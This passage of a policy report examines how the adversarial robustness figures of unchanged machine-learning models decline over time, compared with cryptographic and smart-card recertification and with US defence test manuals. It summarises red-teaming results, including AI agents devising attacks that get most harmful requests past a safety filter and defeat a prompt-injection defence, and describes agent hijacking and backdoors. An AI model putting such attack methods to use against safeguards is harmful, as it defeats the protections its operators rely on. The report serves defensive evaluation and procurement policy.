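| 6 November 2017 | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 0 |
| 23 May 2018 | First-order attack on logit difference | 88.85% | 0.77 |
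| 13 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 0.83 |
| 6 January 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.59% | 1.03 |
| 13 January 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% | 1.06 |
| 28 February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% | 1.20 |
| 28 August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 1.26 |
| 16 October 2019 | First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients | 88.32% | 1.30 |
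| 14 January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% | 1.37 |
| 15 February 2020 | Projected gradient descent with more varied starting points | 88.13% | 1.49 |
| 29 February 2020 (probable) | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% | 1.56 |
| 28 October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% | 1.58 |
| 30 August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | 1.62 |

The leaderboard gives one of these dates as 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year. The intended year may be 2020, which was a leap year and fits the order of the other entries.

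In just under four years, then, researchers took 1.62 points off the figure, or about 0.4 points a year. The loss was not even:

| Year beginning 6 November | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Points lost | Improvements listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89.62% | 88.79% | 0.83 | 2 |
| 2018 | 88.79% | 88.32% | 0.47 | 5 |
| 2019 | 88.32% | 88.04% | 0.28 | 4 |
| 2020 | 88.04% | 88.00% | 0.04 | 1 |

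Nobody beat the last entry in the eight months before the organisers closed the challenge in May 2022. The attacks may have nearly reached the model's true robustness, or people may have lost interest in a small model of handwritten digits. The middle two years support the first explanation, because they had more improvements than the first year but each was much smaller.

The quality of the first test affected the accuracy figure more than the later attacks did, as the organisers' own entries from the opening day show. A one-step attack left the model with 96.36% accuracy. A hundred steps reduced this to 92.52%, and repeating the hundred steps from 50 random starting points reduced it to 89.62%. Using only the one-step attack that day would have overstated accuracy by 6.7 points compared with the most thorough test, which is about four times the further drop that all the later attacks achieved.

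A loss of 1.62 points is also hard to detect in a small test. The ministry's 100-image test would have roughly a one in five chance of showing no change.

The CIFAR-10 series, taken from a copy of the leaderboard that runs to August 2018, is short but shows the split between the two causes clearly. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to the usual 8 steps out of 255.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
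|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2017 | One-step attack (the stronger of two) | 54.92% |
| 10 December 2017 | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| 24 August 2018 | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| 21 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |

Under the best attack on each date, the figure fell from 47.04% to 44.71% in a little over eight months, or 3.4 points a year. This rate overstates the effect of the new attack method, because 1.83 of the 2.33 points came from restarting the old attack ten times, which anyone could have done in December 2017. The new method accounts for at most 0.50 points, or about 0.7 a year.

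This is very probably the adversarially trained model that Croce and Hein re-tested in March 2020, since they give the same original figure of 47.04%. If so, their 44.04% extends the series. It is 1.17 points below the 45.21% that restarts alone could have produced at the beginning, a fall of roughly half a point a year over about two and a quarter years. That is close to the MNIST rate, although two models are weak evidence of a general rate.

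All these figures describe white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. Madry and colleagues kept a separate table for black-box attacks, made while the parameters were still secret, and mixing the two tables would distort the calculated rate of decline. The best black-box attack on the MNIST model left 92.76% accuracy in September 2017. Six weeks later, the first white-box entries stood at 89.62%. This three-point drop came from giving attackers the parameters rather than from six weeks of progress in attack methods. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 63.39% under the best black-box attack and 47.04% under the organisers' best white-box attack. If a military model leaks, a buyer who has only a black-box figure could face a drop of this size overnight, without any new research.

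Half a point a year probably understates the decline a buyer should expect. Each entry records a single submission, and combining submissions image by image would probably give a figure below 88.00%. Both models had also already been trained against strong attacks, unlike many defences a supplier might offer. The inputs are tiny pictures, and there seems to be no comparable series for object detectors, radar imagery or language models. In these series, several years of new attack methods lowered the figure for a well-tested image classifier by a point or two, so when a figure drops by thirty points, the first thing to suspect is the original test.

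### Why the time from publication to defeat misleads

Averaging the time from publication to defeat across a list of broken defences would give the ministry very little information about how long a defence will last. Defensive distillation, for example, lasted eight months, and Meta SecAlign lasted three.

The list contains only defences that someone chose to attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts, in a footnote, over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Its search for image defences found 1,652 papers that might propose one. The search was deliberately over-inclusive, but even if we add the 35 papers whose models Croce and Hein re-tested to the thirty, most published defences have probably never faced an independent attack. Nobody knows how long those defences would last, and leaving them out of the average is no better than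 guessing their lifetimes.

Few published defences are attacked, for practical reasons. Carlini, Rando and colleagues narrowed their list to 211 papers that certainly proposed a defence, differed from one another and came with code. They could run the code from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They also observe that academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers wait until they have broken eight or ten and publish the results together. The recorded date of a defeat is therefore the date the batch was ready. Few people do this work, and Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, finds it strange that dozens of others are not competing with him.

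Even the dates on the list are unreliable. Carlini shared his second attack on the 2024 defence with its inventors six weeks before he published it, and he published it two weeks before the conference where they were to present. The defence's lifetime is therefore negative if counted from the conference. A private attack may leave no date at all. Carlini mentions having broken another dozen or so unpublished defences, and an intelligence service that can fool another country's targeting software would not publish its method.

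These errors work in opposite directions, and their net effect cannot be calculated. Attackers prefer defences that look weak, which makes defences in general seem shorter-lived than they are, while publication delays and secrecy make them seem longer-lived. If a model has survived three years in public, the ministry cannot tell from that alone whether it is strong or nobody has tried to break it.

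### Test suites that lag behind the literature

An attack can be public for years before testers use it. The most systematic count of this delay comes from the neighbouring field of backdoor research. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a pattern in the input. It is a different threat from the adversarial examples behind the ministry's figure, but researchers test defences against both in much the same way. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Of the five attacks these papers used most often, the newest was SIG, which the review dates to 2021. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017.

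About three quarters of the papers appeared in 2023 or later, so the older attacks' extra years of availability explain little of their greater use. Most of the researchers could have used attacks from 2022 onwards but chose the customary ones. A familiar attack lets readers compare a new defence with older ones, which is a decent reason to use it, but it makes a poor acceptance test. Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

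If the people who assemble acceptance tests have the same habits, a suite can carry this year's version number but contain no attack newer than 2021. Its figure is then out of date on the day of delivery, and evaluators who re-attack the model a year later will attribute to new attacks a loss that is really four years old. The acceptance record should therefore give the publication date of the newest attack in the suite next to the date the team finalized the suite. A long gap between the two dates is a warning sign that is easy to check.

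### Attacks written by AI systems

The frozen-model rates date from when people devised the attacks by hand. AI agents can now do some of this work, and if they do it faster, a figure could go out of date sooner.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an agent can break image defences without help. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images to fool the defence. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy without attack. The March 2025 preprint covered 51 implementations of real research defences, plus 24 that Google staff had rewritten as clean exercises for students. The best single agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version, from later that year, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Much more capable models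 have come out since, so today's rate is probably higher.

The best agent in the preprint, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got only 31 of the 51 real defences into a form it could work with, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. Most of the difficulty was in understanding other people's untidy code, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow software library. A military model on old software might get some accidental protection from this, but it would be unwise to count on it, since a human expert could do what the agents could not. Carlini, Rando and colleagues put the cost at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so an attacker can afford to try everything and fail often.

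In *Claudini* (2026), agents went further and wrote new attack algorithms. The researchers gave them 33 existing methods, a way of scoring new ones and a fixed amount of computing per attack, then let them run about a hundred experiments. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an openly released OpenAI model that filters harmful requests. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 held-out requests past the filter, while the best methods from two separate agent runs got 75% and 80% through. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the best earlier automated method succeeded on 82% of 50 test cases, even after careful tuning, and the agents' best method succeeded on all 50. The agents had developed that method on unrelated models.

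Neither target changed between the old attacks and the new ones, so these are frozen-model results, and the jump on the filter is far larger than any in the MNIST series. The test sets are small, but a rise from 19 successes out of 40 to 32 is unlikely to be luck. It is less clear whether to call this new-attack loss. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings, and wholly new ideas were rare. An agent given only one older method to start from did much worse. A skilled person with enough patience could presumably have found the same combinations.

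The agents can do that persistent work cheaply, and both test teams and enemies can use them. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. If buyers adopt that standard, the acceptance test will reveal some losses of robustness that would otherwise have appeared a year after delivery. This conflicts with the view of Tramèr and colleagues, who insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. However, the *Claudini* agents had an easier task than theirs, with a clear score to improve and a library of working code, and the *AutoAdvExBench* agents mostly failed at the part that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed an expert. For now, automated search looks useful as an addition to a human team, but not as a replacement.

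*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that automatically generates prompt injections suited to the defence under test, covered ten defences with five language models. Its attacks succeeded far more often than a fixed set of attacks against many of these defences. Some defences still gave real protection, especially those that work at the level of the whole system around the model.

None of these studies measured how long a fielded model stays unbroken, so the claim that AI shortens that time is still an inference, though a reasonable one. Faster attackers also cannot push a robustness figure below the model's true robustness. For a model like the MNIST one, AI agents might find in a few weeks the 1.62-point drop that took people almost four years, and then find little more. The figure for a model that passed only a weak test can drop much further, and agents could cause that drop much sooner than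 people would.

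## How cryptographic and smart-card certificates deal with new attacks

Buyers of encryption equipment and smart cards have dealt for decades with products that stay the same while attackers improve. Independent laboratories test both kinds of product, and each certificate has an end date. When a new attack weakens a cryptographic algorithm, a standards body withdraws the algorithm from all products on a common schedule. For smart cards, a laboratory responds to new attacks by attacking the particular product again.

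### Encryption modules and the historical list

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data inside a larger product. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, which checks these modules against a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the programme reviews the results. US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as if it were unencrypted.

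A module that passes under the current version, FIPS 140-3, stays on the active list for five years, when agencies may use it in new and existing systems. (Some modules get a two-year interim validation, which NIST introduced in 2024 to help clear a backlog.) The module then moves to the historical list, and agencies may keep it only in systems that already have it. Under NIST's February 2017 policy, which introduced the five-year limit, federal agencies may not buy modules on the historical list, and an agency still using one must make a risk management decision about it. Historical status does not mean that anyone has broken the module. If NIST revokes a validation, agencies must stop using the module.

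A module can also leave the active list early. When someone reports that a module does not meet the standard, NIST and the laboratory that tested it examine the report, and the module can lose its place if they confirm a fault. NIST also investigates the laboratory's test methods, which is sensible because the original test may have been weak.

The five-year limit does not depend on how fast attacks on a given module are improving, and a module does not become weaker on the day its validation ends. The limit sets a date by which somebody has to look at the product again, which takes laboratory time. With over 1,000 active modules on terms of five years or less, the programme must process at least 200 a year to keep the list at its present size.

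NIST's timetable for the change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 put all remaining validations under the older standard on the historical list after 21 September 2026, whatever the condition of the individual module. But NIST also advised agencies to keep using those modules until FIPS 140-3 replacements became available.

### SHA-1 from first weakness to withdrawal

A module can also become historical without changing, because NIST stops approving an algorithm it contains. In one such transition, NIST let vendors update a module's certificate without altering the module, but did not extend the certificate's end date.

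NIST publishes the schedule for these withdrawals and released the first edition, *Transitions*, in January 2011. Barker and Roginsky revised it in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2019). NIST's 2024 draft of the next edition, which has the same title as the 2019 one, proposes further retirements. NIST plans for algorithm changes because someone may break an algorithm or computers may become more powerful.

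Cryptographers allow for computing power by measuring security strength in bits. An algorithm has n bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. The 2024 draft discusses moving from 112 bits to 128, which would multiply the attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

Researchers broke SHA-1, a hash function that reduces a message of any length to a 160-bit string called a hash. People usually sign the hash rather than the whole message. An attacker who finds two messages with the same hash, called a collision, can therefore get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. Finding a collision in a 160-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. A method that needs far fewer reveals a weakness in the function, even if nobody can yet carry it out.

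SHA-1 had been in use since 1995, according to NIST. In 2005, researchers described a theoretical method for finding collisions in it. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new digital signatures in 2011 and banned it for signatures, with limited exceptions, in 2013, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). In August 2015, NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures, time stamps and anything else that depends on collisions being hard to find, but still let them verify old signatures. SecurityWeek reported that companies that issue website certificates stopped using it on 1 January 2017. Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022) describes the first practical collision technique, which researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google disclosed only in February 2017.

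Attacks on other uses of SHA-1 continued to improve, and NIST cites a 2020 paper by Leurent and Peyrin as an example. NIST (2022) announced in December that any validated module with SHA-1 as an approved algorithm would move to the historical list after 31 December 2030. Chris Celi of NIST told vendors they had eight years to submit updated modules, and advised them in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* to submit early because submissions pile up before a deadline. NIST expects that some people will still need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle information protected before then.

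The whole process takes 25 years, but the dangerous use, making new signatures, ended well before the rest. NIST acted against it six years after the first published weakness and six years before anyone produced a collision. It could act before a collision because the 2005 result reduced the estimated computation needed for an attack, but not enough to make the attack practical. NIST also withdrew approval for one use at a time. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to retire a robustness figure for one threat model while keeping it for another.

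### Testing an unchanged smart card again

Smart-card attackers work on physical chips, and their methods improve with better equipment as well as better theory. Poll notes in the university lecture slides *Attacking smartcards* that ten-year-old cards may be easy to break today. Laboratories evaluate smart cards under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products.

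*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for EUCC, the single Common Criteria scheme that has applied in the European Union since 27 February 2025. Suppliers may not assess their own products. A laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The certification body also decides how long the certificate is valid, up to a maximum of five years unless the national authority approves a longer period in advance.

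The regulation provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when the threats have changed. The certificate holder, normally the supplier, can ask for a new vulnerability assessment to confirm that the product resists current attacks. The holder can also ask for a review during the certificate's last nine months. The same laboratory then repeats the work that new threats could affect, mainly the search for exploitable weaknesses, and reuses earlier results where they still apply.

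*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a European Commission amendment, sets out the possible outcomes of a re-assessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later end date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope, perhaps leaving out the function that failed. A re-assessment normally uses the versions of the attack documents that apply on the day it begins. A card certified in 2026 and re-assessed in 2029 would therefore be tested against the 2029 list, while an evaluation already under way when the list changes can finish on the old one.

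A supplier has little reason to request a test that it might fail, so the certification body can open a review for other justified reasons, and the national authority must sample at least 4% of certificates each year. The authority chooses by risk, so cards that concern it are more likely to be sampled than others. Random selection at the 4% minimum would give each certificate roughly a one in five chance of being sampled over five years.

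Retesting at the same laboratory saves money, but a laboratory that missed a weakness the first time may miss it again. This would be a larger drawback in machine learning, where weak original tests explain many of the large drops in robustness figures.

A newly discovered vulnerability starts a separate process, in which the certificate holder must analyse its effect and work out how much effort an attacker would need. If the certificate covers attacks of that strength and the holder can fix the weakness, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate. The body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or for up to a year in total with the national authority's permission. The holder must inform purchasers of a suspension.

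Many cards combine a certified chip with another company's software. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory testing the complete card relies on the chip's earlier evaluation, which may be out of date even if the card is new. The regulation's articles on composite products set no maximum age for the earlier results. They refer instead to technical documents on composite evaluation, which the Commission lists by version in the regulation's first annex. The regulation does require the holder of a chip's certificate to warn holders of dependent certificates about a potential vulnerability. A defence ministry could likewise rely on out-of-date results if it buys a targeting system built around a model that someone else tested two years earlier.

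### The attack list and its scoring system

The list of smart-card attacks comes from an expert group called the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). According to Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, its members include chip and card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The group's work had reached version 2.9 by May 2013. Government agencies from five European countries contributed to Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the EUCC version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), and the December 2025 amendment made it part of the scheme. Other schemes keep their own lists, such as GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025).

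ENISA's list includes physically altering the chip, disturbing it while it calculates, inferring secret keys from signals it gives off, and attacking its software. Laboratories must consider every attack on the list but need to carry out only the relevant ones, which they choose with the certification body. ENISA also encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. The public document only outlines the attacks, and certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions. A military attack list could use the same split between public and restricted material.

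The document also contains a points system for rating the effort an attack takes. Evaluators score two phases separately and add the scores. In the identification phase, someone develops the attack and shows that it works on the card. In the exploitation phase, another attacker repeats it from written instructions. If the easiest attack scores 31 or more, the card resists attackers with "high" potential. If it scores 25 to 30, the card resists only attackers with "moderate" potential.

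Under this system, a card's score can fall even if the card has not changed. The effort of inventing an attack counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets and the EUCC scheme then harmonises. After that date, evaluators count only the effort of applying the known technique. The example below is invented but uses ENISA's point values. In it, the attack at first takes experts in several fields more than a month.

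| Factor | Identification, attack still new | Identification, after the set date | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the card | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Number of cards needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 14 | 14 |

The attack scores 19 + 14 = 33 while it is new, so the card meets the "high" standard. Later the attack scores 14 + 14 = 28, so the card no longer meets it.

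The scores involve judgement. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, so evaluators often have to estimate how long a full attack would take. The developer can dispute their scores, but both sides use the same scale, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

### What carries over to machine-learning models

The ministry could put an end date on its 60% robustness figure without knowing how fast attacks on its classifier will improve. It could also copy the distinction between buying and using, so that when the figure expires, the ministry would stop ordering copies of the model but units in service could keep running it while someone weighs the risk. That rule may not suit a military model, because an opponent will attack the units already in service.

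Re-testing an unchanged product should be easier with a model than with a chip. Physical attacks can destroy the card under test, so a laboratory may need many samples. A test team can copy a model file exactly, attack the copies as often as it likes, and reuse the altered images it saved during acceptance testing.

A maintained attack list is harder to set up. AutoAttack is probably the closest thing for image classifiers, but it does not cover printed patches, object detectors or agents. Machine learning seems to have no counterpart to JHAS, where suppliers and evaluators agree on a minimum list of attacks that certification rules then make binding. Anyone setting up a military version would have to decide how much influence to give suppliers. Card vendors have a conflict of interest because they help choose the attacks their own products will face, but they also know their chips well enough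 to suggest attacks that outsiders would miss.

Even a good list of attacks would be only a minimum. A team testing a model would need ENISA's instruction to search for new variants at least as much as a chip laboratory does, because adaptive attacks have to be tailored to the particular defence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Cryptographers and smart-card evaluators can estimate the resources an attack needs, and their certificates depend on those estimates. Machine learning has few agreed figures of this kind. A rule that no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps limits the size of the change, but does not show how much money or skill is needed to find it. Robust accuracy does not measure those resources either. Some researchers, including Mujkanovic and colleagues, have reported how long individual attacks took to build, but only after the attacks had worked.

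Someone could adapt the smart-card table to AI models, with points for computing power, queries, expertise and access to the parameters. The point values might not stay useful for long, because AI agents can already do some of an attack developer's work for a few dollars. A score that depended heavily on human expertise would need frequent revision.

Cryptographic estimates can also be wrong, because they are based on the best published attack. The estimated strength of SHA-1 fell in 2005, when researchers published a better attack. But a practical collision came only twelve years later, and NIST used that time to move people away from the dangerous uses. Machine-learning researchers usually announce a new attack by running it successfully, so the buyer gets no such warning. Defensive distillation and several later defences were broken in this way.

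Some models do decline slowly, and a five-year certificate would have done little harm for the two frozen models in the public challenges. But a sound model and a badly tested one can have the same robustness figure on the day of acceptance.

The pass mark also differs. A smart card fails if the laboratory finds one practical attack within the strength that the certificate covers. The ministry, however, accepted its classifier knowing that attacks already worked on 30 of the 90 images it otherwise classified correctly. Another successful attack is therefore not enough to show whether the model is still acceptable. The ministry has to measure the new robustness figure and compare it with a minimum.

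NIST could tell agencies to replace SHA-1 with SHA-2 or SHA-3, but a ministry that withdraws a model may find that no available replacement does better under the same attacks.

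## What defence test policy requires after fielding

US defence test policy has no rule for AI models as plain as the EU's smart-card rule, which lets a laboratory test an unchanged card again because attackers have improved. It requires testing to continue after a system enters service, and several paragraphs mention changing threats. However, the manual that names attacks on a model's inputs lets each programme decide what will trigger a new test. A second manual lists new attacks as a reason to test again, but it covers cyber attacks and does not name attacks on a model's inputs.

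The US Department of Defense sorts its testing by purpose. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults and check a system against its specification. Operational testing examines whether the system's intended users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines whether the system survives attack and, for a weapon, whether it does the damage it should. It now includes cyber and electronic attack. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, Instruction 5000.98 replaced Instruction 5000.89 for these two kinds of test, and five manuals supply the detail. Instruction 5000.89 still governs developmental testing. Some recent documents carry the name Department of War, which the department began using in September 2025.

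### The manual on testing AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, so it applies to an image classifier like the ministry's. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, such as language models, until test procedures for them mature.

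The exclusion applies to agents like the one in CAISI's hijacking test. Instruction 5000.98 covers every system the department buys through the normal acquisition system, so an agent bought that way would still need operational testing. But the AI manual gives testers no procedures for attacking such an agent, at acceptance or later.

It is unclear whether the rules require even one attack on a classifier's inputs. Paragraph 3.4.a of the manual requires live-fire testing to include "evasion", which the glossary defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that, for example, it gives inaccurate results. This definition covers adversarial examples. But the manual calls for evaluations of survivability and lethality only "as applicable", so a programme might argue that software used at a desk to sort pictures needs no live-fire test.

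The wording for operational testing is weaker. Paragraph 3.1.b(1) gives robustness against adversarial inputs as one example of a performance measure, and paragraph 3.2.b(2)(b) lists performance under adversarial attack among the things testing "may include". A programme could therefore complete its operational tests without producing a robustness figure, and if it never measured one, it would have no figure to renew.

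Paragraph 1.2 extends the department's testing policy into operations and sustainment, when the department is using and maintaining a system. Paragraph 3.2.a repeats this and adds that testing must keep pace with the "development cadence of the AI model". This helps when a supplier updates a model every month, but it doesn't indicate when to retest a frozen model, which has no development cadence.

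Three other paragraphs bear more directly on a re-attack.

Paragraph 3.7.a(3) requires the program manager, the official responsible for buying and supporting the system, to write a sustainment plan. The plan must include "the criteria that will trigger OT&E, LFT&E, and reporting" after fielding (OT&E and LFT&E are operational and live-fire test and evaluation). The manual does not list any mandatory criteria. A program manager could meet this requirement by writing "a newly published attack that fits our threat model", or by writing only "any retraining of the model".

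Paragraph 4.1.a(9) is the best argument for a compulsory re-attack. It requires the programme's test strategy, which sets out what testers will do and when, to include the metrics that will need re-evaluation during service. It gives two reasons for this, the evolution of the system and "the rapidly changing threat environment". Because the second reason is separate from the first, it should apply even to a system that has not changed.

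The glossary does not define "threat", so its meaning is open to argument. Defence planners often take it to mean what a particular opponent can do, according to intelligence, so a university's conference paper would not yet count. A broader reading that counts the paper seems better for machine learning, because an opponent who reads it and downloads the code has the capability the same day. Even on that reading, the paragraph only requires the strategy to include certain metrics. If the strategy listed ordinary accuracy but omitted robust accuracy, testers would measure the wrong thing when they retested.

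Paragraph 4.1.a(11) requires a monitoring plan to find "changes to design or environment" that may call for more testing. A new attack on a frozen model changes neither, unless "environment" includes the enemy. The monitoring tools in paragraph 4.3.b(5) and (6) include automatic alerts, a way of returning to an earlier version, and detection of data drift, which is a gradual change in the inputs the model receives. These tools would not reveal a new attack before an opponent used it. An alert might sound afterwards if the model's mistakes were obvious enough.

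Suppose the United States had bought the ministry's classifier before attack B appeared. If the program manager's plan lists only model updates and new sensors as triggers for retesting, nobody has to test the classifier against attack B, and the acceptance record will still show 60%. The manual doesn't set an interval for reviewing test results or a date when they expire.

Two of its other provisions affect repeat testing. Paragraph 4.3.b(1) requires testers to automate their tests, including security tests, as far as possible, which should make a standard suite easy to rerun. Paragraph 3.2.b(2)(e) allows the independent test dataset to grow over time so that it represents operations better. This is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but the test team should keep the original images as a separate set and report the robustness figure for them on its own line.

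The department also publishes guidebooks, which are advisory. In February 2025 it issued one on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The guidebook lists a model's sensitivity to small input changes among the reasons testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, and warns that the guidance will probably need updates.

### The cyber manual and its list of changes

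The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103, 2026) took effect on 25 February 2026. Under Paragraph 3.1.a(4), it applies to systems in sustainment "when those systems have changes as outlined in Paragraph 3.2.a.(13)". Under Paragraph 3.2.a.(13), planners are to assess changes in risk from eleven sources, which fall into three groups.

| What has changed | Items in paragraph 3.2.a(13) |
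|---|---|
| The system, its parts or its connections | (a) software releases; (b) modifications; (c) baseline upgrades; (h) new or changed components; (i) new or changed technology; (j) external systems, including supply chains |
| The attackers, or what people know about weaknesses | (d) evolving or emerging threat capabilities; (e) newly identified vulnerabilities; (f) new attack vectors; (g) new tactics, techniques and procedures |
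| The mission | (k) performance requirements and ways of using the system |

Items (d) to (g) can all occur without any change to the system. Together with paragraph 3.1.a(4), they come close to requiring a new test whenever a new attack appears.

A programme that did not want the test could make two arguments. The stronger one relies on paragraph 3.2.a, which directs planners to plan test events "as applicable". The programme might claim that it had assessed the new risk on paper and found that no test was necessary. The weaker argument is that paragraph 3.1.a(4) refers to systems that "have changes", and a frozen system has none. This is a poor argument because the cross-reference brings in the whole list and would be partly meaningless if only changes to the system counted.

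Other paragraphs make that harder. Paragraph 4.2.c(1) requires test plans to let testing respond to changing threats. Paragraph 4.3.a(8) requires plans to include all relevant techniques that threat actors use, and planners must look for these in open and commercial sources as well as government intelligence. Paragraph 4.3.a(2) forbids planners from leaving out a component because they know it will fail. The AI manual would benefit from the same provision, since a program manager who has read about attack B has a reason not to run it.

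The department uses the Risk Management Framework to decide whether to permit a system to run and connect to its networks. Paragraph 2.7.f requires cyber developmental testing before every such decision throughout the system's life. A model whose permission comes up for renewal should therefore get some cyber testing even if nobody has noticed a new attack. How often that happens depends on the terms of the permission, because Manual 5000.103 sets no general interval. It requires each programme to plan and update how often it tests in sustainment.

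The manual also makes later tests easier. Under paragraph 3.2.b(4), acceptance testers use a digital copy of the system, an integration laboratory or another test asset that can support testing for the rest of the system's life. Under paragraph 3.3.d, a test on a closed range needs neither separate permission to operate nor a certified red team. A copy of the ministry's classifier on an isolated computer would probably qualify, so paperwork would be a poor reason to delay a test.

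### Whether an attack on a model's inputs is a cyber attack

All this helps the ministry only if Manual 5000.103 covers adversarial examples, which is unclear from the text. The AI entry in the manual's appendix on attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can reach a system, covers poisoning of training data and model parameters, extraction of the model, and "altered analytics and other attacks". "Other attacks" might include evasion, but the entry does not mention it by name, although the department had done so in the AI manual more than a year earlier.

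The glossary's definition of a cyberspace threat is more useful. In short, it is anything that may harm operations through an information system by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. Applied to the attacks described earlier, this definition gives different answers for different threat models:

- An opponent who breaks into a data link and alters the pixels of an image has modified information without permission. This is a cyber attack on any reading.
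- An opponent who uses a prompt injection against an agent has not broken into anything. But if the agent then sends out files or changes records, the harm comes through an information system and involves disclosure or modification, so the attack very probably counts.
- An opponent who paints a misleading pattern on a ship's deck has altered the ship. The camera records it correctly and no one has tampered with any data. This looks more like camouflage, and a programme could reasonably exclude it.

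The items about new attacks in paragraph 3.2.a(13) refer specifically to new cyberspace attack vectors and techniques, words that are hard to apply to a painted deck that makes a classifier report a fishing vessel. A supporter of the wider reading could still cite the glossary's definition of a cyberspace event, which would cover the painted deck because it includes any occurrence or condition that may affect a system's behaviour and cause it to lose a required capability. Under the manual, testers also look for "other system faults", not only cyber vulnerabilities.

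There is a strong case, then, for including attacks on the image file in cyber testing, but only a weak case for including physical patterns. This is a problem because an enemy who can't reach the image file may still be able to paint a pattern on a deck. A programme that leaves patterns out of cyber testing must still test against them elsewhere, since paragraph 3.1.f preserves the separate duties to do operational and survivability testing. For those duties, the programme has to return to the AI manual and to whatever triggers the program manager chose.

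A program manager can close the gap without new policy. Paragraph 3.7.a(3) of the AI manual allows any sensible trigger, so the manager can copy items (e), (f) and (g) from the cyber manual into the sustainment plan and specify that they include digital and physical attacks on the model's inputs.

### The autonomous weapons directive

If a model helps a weapon select or engage targets, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), may also apply. The directive sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Its provisions on repeat testing, like the monitoring paragraph in the AI manual, mainly concern changes to the weapon's design or operating environment. Where the directive applies, paragraph 4.1.b(8) of the AI manual requires test plans to satisfy it.

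The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons will not apply to every military model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive's categories depend on how much an operator controls a weapon's choice of target. The article finds it unclear where AI agents that gather information and propose plans to a commander fit. A classifier that sorts imagery for analysts may therefore fall outside the directive, even if its mistakes end up in a target list.

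The directive is also due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was due by the end of September and was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. A buyer should check which version is in force before quoting it in a test plan. The annual review applies to the directive and does not require anyone to re-test the weapons under it.

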